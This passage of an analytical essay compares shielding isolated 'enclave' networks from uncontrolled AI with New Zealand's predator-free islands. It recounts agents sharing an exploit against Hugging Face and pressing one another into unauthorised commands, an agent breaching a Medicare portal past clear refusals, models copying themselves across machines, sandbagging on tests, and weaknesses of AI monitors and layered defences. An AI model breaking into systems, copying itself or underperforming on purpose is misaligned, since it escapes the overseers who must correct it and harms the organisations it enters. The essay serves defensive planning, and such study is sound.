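1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

and when that happens, usually only one or two get in. If the attackers are agents that tell each other what they find, the same 63% is the chance that all 1,000 get in. The July attack went much like this. One agent devised a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds were using it, as Greenblatt (2026) recounts in a summary of the joint investigation.

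The agents' knowledge also survived repairs, whereas rats leave no instructions for other rats to use after a fence is mended. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store in early July, it wiped the messages there, but some of the agents it then tested had gone through training while the earlier message board was in use, and they soon set up another. On 19 July a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

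OpenAI's answer is to use several independent layers of security, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can keep its gains. Let *q* be the chance that one try defeats a layer, *k* the number of layers and *m* the number of tries at each. An attacker that has to start again from outside after every failure defeats all *k* layers with probability *q*^*k* on each try. One that keeps its place gets through with probability

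*P* = (1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*)^*k*

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of three layers on any try, and each failure sends it back to the first layer, it has about a 6% chance of getting through all three in 60 attempts. If it can keep its progress and try each layer 20 times, its chance rises to 68%. Extra layers therefore help much less against an attacker that can probe quietly, and most of their benefit comes from somebody noticing the failed tries and throwing the attacker out.

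There is less evidence about deception. While attacking Hugging Face, one agent proposed emailing the owner of some data to ask for access, but raised an ethical problem with doing so, and another agent vetoed it. Some agents declined to join the attack. But agents also persuaded each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's systems, then ran them after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. If a stranger's message can persuade an agent, a well-informed message might persuade a tired member of staff, though this is a guess about people from evidence about AI.

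The objection is strongest against a filtered network, because an attacker can test the filter repeatedly and see what happens. OpenAI's agents did this for weeks with the package store. An attacker can learn almost nothing about a network with no connection, because each attempt needs a person to carry something in, and the attacker may never find out why it failed.

Intelligent attackers have also long tried to get into isolated networks. The groups behind the USB campaigns could study their targets, deceive staff and improve their tools, and governments probably funded many of them. They got in, but apparently by a narrow set of routes. Nobody knows how many isolated networks they failed to enter, so their success rate is unknown, and the known attacks were all carried out by people. An AI system that could run thousands of such campaigns at once would at least make far more attempts.

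OpenAI also recommends that organisations continuously attack their own defences with AI agents, because new gaps keep appearing as staff make changes. Researchers did something similar when they released rats on islands, but the rats were all male and could not have founded a population on their own. An enclave that tested its boundary this way would have to bring in an AI system capable of breaching it.

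## Detecting, removing and outlasting uncontrolled AI

New Zealand's refuges last because staff usually find and kill an arrival before it breeds. Their success depends on how often pests arrive, how long staff take to notice one and then to remove it, and how fast it multiplies. Nobody has measured any of these for uncontrolled AI in an enclave. But researchers have timed an AI model copying itself from one test machine to another, and a break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 is a well-documented case of slow detection.

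### How fast AI can copy itself

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which software runs on powerful processors. To spread without permission, a model would have to get hold of its weights, obtain a machine that can run them, install itself there and keep control of the machine. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests these abilities separately with 20 kinds of task. The Institute tested seven leading models in 2025. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The models were good at renting machines from cloud companies, but they all failed an identity check of the kind banks use.

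A model that fails the component tasks almost certainly can't self-replicate, but passing them all would not prove that it could. The accompanying paper, also called *RepliBench*, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still weakest at installing themselves on new machines and staying there, and the Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

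Those models are now more than a year old. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested newer ones for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so the Claude models copied a different model whose weights are public. But Qwen3.6-27B, a public model small enough to run on one graphics processor, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs.

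In the longest test, the researchers started this small model once, on a machine in Canada, and did nothing more. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Every target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had made sure each copy could reach the next target. The test is therefore good evidence of how fast the model can copy itself, but little evidence of how often a copy would find a machine it could break into.

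The models were also following instructions. The UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to do so after researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them suitable machines.

### Growth measured in hours

Suppose that every copy tries to make another every *τ* minutes and succeeds with probability *s*. One copy then becomes, on average,

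*N*(*t*) = (1 + *s*)^(*t*/*τ*)

after a time *t*. The table takes *τ* as 54 minutes. The 33% is the small model's success rate, and 6% is the rate for a larger public model when the attempt came from a copy two steps down the chain.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Time to double | Copies after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 minutes | More than 100 million |
| 33% | About 2 hours | About 2,200 |
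| 6% | About 11 hours | About 5 |

A pair of Norway rats becomes about 16 in a little over three months, so their numbers double roughly once a month. Even the slowest case in the table doubles about 70 times as fast. Staff on Ulva Island have four to seven weeks to kill a pregnant rat before her young start moving around, while staff in an enclave might have less than an hour before the first new copy of an AI is running.

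The number of machines limits this growth, just as the food on an island limits the number of rats. An enclave with two computers powerful enough to run a capable model could have at most two copies running, however fast they spread. With no such computers, an arrival could not multiply as a working model. This limit holds even if nobody notices the arrival, but it weakens as smaller models become more capable. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the small model already did better than one with more than four times as many weights (33% against 19%).

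### Keeping hold of the machines

An uncontrolled AI that copied itself would still have to keep the copies running while people outside tried to shut them down. METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, uses the term "rogue replication" for AI that can get the resources it needs, hold on to them and avoid being shut down. In November 2025, METR judged it very unlikely that OpenAI's agents would be capable of rogue replication within six months if trends held, mainly because agents do much worse in messy real settings than on tests. OpenAI had to approve that assessment before METR could publish it.

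In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that the agents could not have made it robust against a serious effort to find and stop it, but expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models. None had the right to approve the published report, though each could have withdrawn without explanation.

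An enclave's prospects depend heavily on how quickly the companies can find and close down rogue deployments. If they are quick, few deployments will last long enough to attack an enclave, and each of those will resemble a lone male stoat, which does damage but leaves no descendants. If deployments last, more will keep arriving from a population that nobody can clear.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare, and read public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages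 that the government released to parliament.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has a record of the incident, by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
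| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI found the intrusion only by looking back through billions of past runs, then took four more weeks to tell anyone. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it a day and a half later. A weekend passed before they began to check the claim. By contrast, staff at Maungatautari reached a damaged fence in under three hours and found no sign that anything had entered.

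Services Australia's own systems never raised an alarm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The portal did refuse some of the agent's requests. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said these were clear refusals, and the agent found a way around them. A refused request is a bit like a footprint in a tracking tunnel, because it is only useful if somebody looks at it.

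The delay did little harm this time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or set up continuing access, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The portal was also an old public website, which an enclave would not have. Hugging Face detected intruders within days in July, so slow detection isn't inevitable. But an intruder trying to stay could have used the 84 days to spread to every machine it was able to break into.

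We also can't work out a rate of arrivals from this case. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but that number covers only what its review has found so far, and most organisations can't check for themselves. An enclave that heard of no intrusions could not conclude that there had been none.

### Traps and trained dogs

The nearest thing to a trap would be a decoy, such as a file or account that staff have no reason to use. Any use of it would come from an intruder or a mistake, so false alarms would be rare. Like a rat trap, a decoy works best if staff set it up before an intruder arrives. But an intelligent intruder might recognise it. The UK AI Security Institute found a few cases in which models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

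Staff could also use an AI system to detect intruders, much as sanctuaries use trained dogs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and warns that several of the properties that make this work are weakening. An enclave's monitor would have less information than a developer's, because it would see the actions of an intruder running on someone else's computers but not its reasoning.

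A dog also has no reason to help a stoat, whereas an AI monitor might help the system it is meant to catch. The monitor might share that system's training, and therefore its blind spots, and it would itself be a capable AI inside the enclave. Ordinary software that records every connection and raises an alarm about any new one would be less capable but easier to trust. On a small network where the same machines do the same things every day, it might detect an intruder in minutes.

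Testing an AI system before letting it in has a similar weakness. When instructed, some models can deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities while still doing well on harmless tasks. The Institute's tools for detecting this were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. The Institute found no sign of models doing this without being told to in more than 2,700 transcripts, but its monitor might have missed it.

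### Searches that find nothing

Researchers can release rats with radio collars to measure how often a search finds them, but nobody knows how often a search would find a hidden AI system. Searching is also expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on having its models review about 50 petabytes of records (50 million gigabytes) with some 7,000 processors. Kwon said the review had found no further incidents involving Australian websites and that the company would adjust if it found more. Such a search can't establish much more than that, and it can do so only where the records are complete and the intruder has not altered them.

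Time helps rat managers more than it would help an enclave. Rats that survive a bait drop become easier to detect as they breed, but a copy of an AI model can sit on a disk without running, which leaves no activity to detect. The copy may still work after ten years, by which time any rat that survived the drop would have died.

### Wiping a machine

Removing uncontrolled AI from a single computer is more certain than removing predators from an island with any bait drop, because staff can disconnect the computer from everything else, erase it and reinstall its software from a trusted copy, or destroy it and buy another. The Australian government chose to retire the Medicare portal, an old system whose data the responsible minister wanted moved to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

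The difficulty grows with the number of machines. Suppose that an intruder may be on 1,000 of them and that staff clean each one successfully with probability 0.999. The chance that they clean them all is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

On Henderson Island, poison killed about 99.9% of the rats, but the survivors repopulated the island. Wiping a computer a second time with an independent method would raise the chance of removing an uncontrolled AI to about 99.9%, much as a second bait drop covers gaps in the first. The second wipe doesn't help if both methods miss the same hiding place. For example, erasing the disk doesn't remove software stored in some of the computer's chips.

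Before cleaning any machines, staff would also need to disconnect them from one another, or a copy of the AI on a machine they had not reached could move back to one they had cleaned. They would need new passwords, since an intruder that knows the old ones can return. The trusted backup has to be older than the intrusion. An organisation that keeps eight weekly backups and finds an intruder 84 days after it got in has no clean backup left.

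An enclave with a few dozen machines, all listed and replaceable, could remove an uncontrolled AI with more certainty than the Department of Conservation can clear an island of pests. A district full of phones, cameras, old laptops and factory controllers would be more like Auckland Island, where a mouse could be living almost anywhere.

### Five enclaves and one shared flaw

People could build several enclaves in case one fails. Kākāpō live on more than one island, so the species would survive if rats reached one of them. If five enclaves each have a 0.2 chance of failing in some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000.

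Independence does most of the work here. Suppose that there is also a 0.05 chance of something that breaches every enclave at once, such as a flaw in an operating system they all use. With *n* enclaves, an individual failure chance *p* and a shared failure chance *c*, the chance of losing them all is

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*

| Number of enclaves | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared weakness |
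|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5.0% |

The shared weakness makes the loss of all five enclaves about 157 times as likely. A fourth or fifth enclave then adds almost no protection, while cutting the chance of a shared failure from 5% to 1% would reduce the risk of losing all five to about 1%. If people can rebuild lost enclaves from a surviving one, as managers restock cleared islands with birds, the chance of losing everything within ten periods is about 0.3% with independent enclaves and 40% with the shared weakness. All these inputs are invented, and nobody has data to estimate them.

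New Zealand's refuges also share some weaknesses. A heavy seeding year raises rat numbers across a whole region, bird flu can reach every island where seabirds land, and many sanctuaries rely on the same few funders. Enclaves would share another weakness, because agents that pass on what they find, as OpenAI's did in July, could soon use a method that works on one enclave against all the others.

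Enclaves could reduce the shared risk by using different hardware, operating systems and suppliers. Each would then need its own experts to maintain its unusual equipment, and a rare system with few users may have undiscovered flaws. Separate funding and managers would also help, since a bad decision can spread as easily as a software flaw.

### Parts from outside

Like a fenced sanctuary, an enclave would need staff and money every year for as long as the danger lasted. Both could become harder to keep after years without an incident, because people might doubt that the threat was still there.

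The enclave would also need replacement computers. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a town or a power company would have to buy them. New Zealand's sanctuaries can buy their mesh, traps and bait from a mainland full of rats because rats have no control over the factories. Uncontrolled AI, however, might get into the companies that design chips, write software or deliver parts, and then every delivery would be suspect.

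A stockpile would postpone the problem, but an enclave that depends on computers can't last indefinitely without a supplier it can trust. If it runs 1,000 machines, a tenth of them fail each year and it has 500 spares, the spares last five years. After that the number of working machines falls by a tenth a year, to about 590 at the end of the tenth year. Simpler equipment and more work by hand would let the enclave last longer, and so would older chips, which more factories can make.

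### Whether time is on the enclave's side

New Zealand's refuges also give people time, which has so far been useful because people's methods improved while the rats' abilities did not. Tīeke and kākāpō survived on islands for decades while people learned to clear predators from larger areas.

AI does improve. The success rates that Air and colleagues measured rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, but those gains came from developers who trained new models with enormous amounts of computing power. A copied model running on stolen machines does not necessarily improve. Whether waiting helps the enclave or its attackers therefore depends mainly on whether uncontrolled systems could train more capable successors or get newer models that companies had built. Defenders would gradually catch up if those systems could do neither, but otherwise an enclave would be weakest just when its spare parts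 ran out.

Even a temporary enclave could keep water and electricity running for some months and preserve trustworthy software and records from which people could rebuild other systems. But rebuilding would be pointless until somebody had dealt with the AI outside.

### Acting on the outside

Predator Free 2050 aims to remove the predators outside the refuges. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study from the American research organisation RAND, examines how a rogue AI might be removed once it has spread across the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. It covers three extreme measures that a country could in principle take alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised "tool AI" built to fight the rogue system.

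A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The United States set one off in 1962, about 400 km above the Pacific, as 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* recounts. Using such a pulse against AI would also wreck equipment that people depend on, and another nuclear power might take it for an attack and retaliate, according to a study summarized in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025).

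Shutting down the internet would be extremely hard because it has so many cables and alternative routes, and succeeding would have devastating economic costs. Like the sea around an island, a shutdown would prevent movement, but it would leave every copy of the AI in place, and people would still have to clear the machines on each side.

Tool AI need not destroy infrastructure, but the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* warns that the rogue system might exploit the tool. The article compares tool AI to the cane toads that Australians introduced in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles but killed many other species, as the stoats released in New Zealand did.

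Deep News reports that the study found none of the three reliable. Each would at best suppress the AI, because copies on shielded or switched-off machines would probably survive. Governments might also lose time working out what was attacking them. In an exercise RAND has run four times, participants played senior American officials advising on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. Hugging Face also had difficulty identifying its attacker in July.

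A less drastic proposal is to defend ordinary systems so well that rogue AI can do little harm anywhere. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would protect people against AI directed by criminals or hostile states as well as AI that nobody controls. Containing AI at its source does not help when its owner wants it to attack. The drawback is that defenders would have to protect every important system in a country, as the team at Russell has to trap on land belonging to about 1,000 owners.

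Enclaves could make the harsher measures less harmful. The weka that managers moved off Kapiti escaped the poison, and similarly, a water plant that can run for three months without outside connections would keep running through an internet shutdown. If hospitals and power stations could do the same, governments could consider a longer shutdown. However, disconnecting a network would not shield its electronics from an electromagnetic pulse.
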